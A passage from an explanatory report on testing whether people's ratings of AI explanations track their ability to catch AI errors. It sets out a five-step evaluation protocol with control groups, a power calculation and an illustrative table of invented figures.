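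Neither case involved ratings of how understandable an explanation was, so they don't show how quickly such ratings would lose their value. But a developer who trains a model to write explanations that people call clear would be using the same method. Because the correlations in the questionnaire studies were weak, this training could raise ratings a lot without improving decisions.

### What ratings are good for

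Ratings are useful because people can give them even when nobody knows the right answer. A bank can ask its staff every day how clear an AI's explanations are, but may wait months to find out which loans went bad. A sudden drop in ratings could reveal that an update has broken the display or filled the explanations with jargon.

Low ratings are also useful for finding explanations that nobody can follow. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, for example, gave the fake explanations very low scores. But radiologists in Baskerville and colleagues' study gave a low ranking to plots that had exposed flaws in the AI's logic, and participants in Silva and colleagues' study disliked the table of probabilities but answered no less accurately with it. Developers should therefore ask users why a design scored low before discarding it, and should not stop testing a design just because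 it scored high.

For some questions, people's own reports are the most direct evidence. If staff say that reading the explanations is exhausting, their reading times do not prove them wrong. Schuff and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people preferred a slower way of entering data, as long as it was no more than 20% slower, although their times alone would have suggested the opposite preference.

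People's impressions also affect whether they use a system at all. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach describe the feeling that a technology is transparent as a crucial influence on trust, satisfaction and use. An explanation that would help people catch errors can't help if they don't use the system. Developers can use ratings to spot this risk, even when the design itself works.

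Schuff and colleagues give an example from teaching. Students in classes that made them work through problems learned more than students in ordinary lectures, but felt they had learned less. They seem to have mistaken the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. Because the researchers measured both what students learned and how much they felt they had learned, they found an obstacle that test scores alone would not have shown, and could suggest ways to deal with it. An interface that makes overseers decide before they see the AI's answer may meet similar resistance. If a test shows that it reduces overreliance, low ratings are a reason to explain its purpose to overseers or make it less tiresome, rather than remove it.

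### How to test whether a rating works

A developer who wants to use ratings as evidence about oversight can test the ratings on the system being overseen. For example, an insurer might want to know whether its claims staff can use an AI's explanations to decide which payments to approve.

1. **State the decision.** Write down who will decide what, and which mistakes matter most. Choose the smallest difference worth acting on before collecting any data, such as a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of the AI's errors that staff accept.

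2. **Measure discrimination on cases with known errors.** Use many different mistakes that the system really made. Include right answers too, and report how often staff accept each. Have staff record their own answer before they see the AI's. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, decisions took place in more than one step.

3. **Include two control groups.** Randomly assign staff to see the AI's answer alone, the answer with a placebic explanation, or the answer with the real explanation. The placebic text should be as long and as fluent as the real one.

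4. **Collect ratings on the same cases.** Ask about understanding separately from trust, helpfulness and effort. Collect the rating before staff learn whether the AI was right, so that success cannot influence it. Half the staff should rate the explanation before deciding and half afterwards, to check whether the decision affects the rating.

5. **Report the link at each level of comparison.** For people, test whether those who give higher ratings discriminate better within each group. For cases, test whether staff accept more of the AI's errors when they rate the explanation above their own average. For designs, state whether the best-rated one also produces the best decisions.

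To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 50%, the insurer needs nearly 400 judgements of wrong answers for each design. Forty people who each judge ten wrong answers would provide that many, but the insurer would need somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

Comparing people is harder. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of accepting each right answer and a 50% chance of accepting each wrong one, and judges ten of each. Luck alone gives their discrimination score a standard deviation of about 20 points, which could easily hide a real link between people's scores and their ratings. The insurer should therefore report how reliable the individual scores are or give each person many more cases.

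If half the AI's answers in a test are wrong, staff may become more suspicious than they would be at work, where errors are rare. Mixing the errors into a larger set of ordinary cases takes longer but gives a better idea of which errors staff would notice at work.

The control groups make the results much easier to interpret, as these invented figures show:

| Display | Rated understanding, out of 7 | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
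|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.9 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Placebic explanation | 4.9 | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Real explanation | 5.2 | 88% | 58% | 30 points |

The real explanation raised ratings by 1.3 points compared with the answer alone, but the empty text raised them by 1.0. The real explanation also improved discrimination by ten points, while the empty text only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers. A report that gave only the ratings would have been correct that the explanations helped, but the ratings would have been nearly as high if the explanations had been empty.

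If the ratings also predicted which errors staff accepted, the insurer could use them to choose cases for a second check. It would need to repeat the test after a major update to the AI, since a new model may make different mistakes and explain them differently. It would also need to do so if developers had started rewriting the explanations to raise their ratings.
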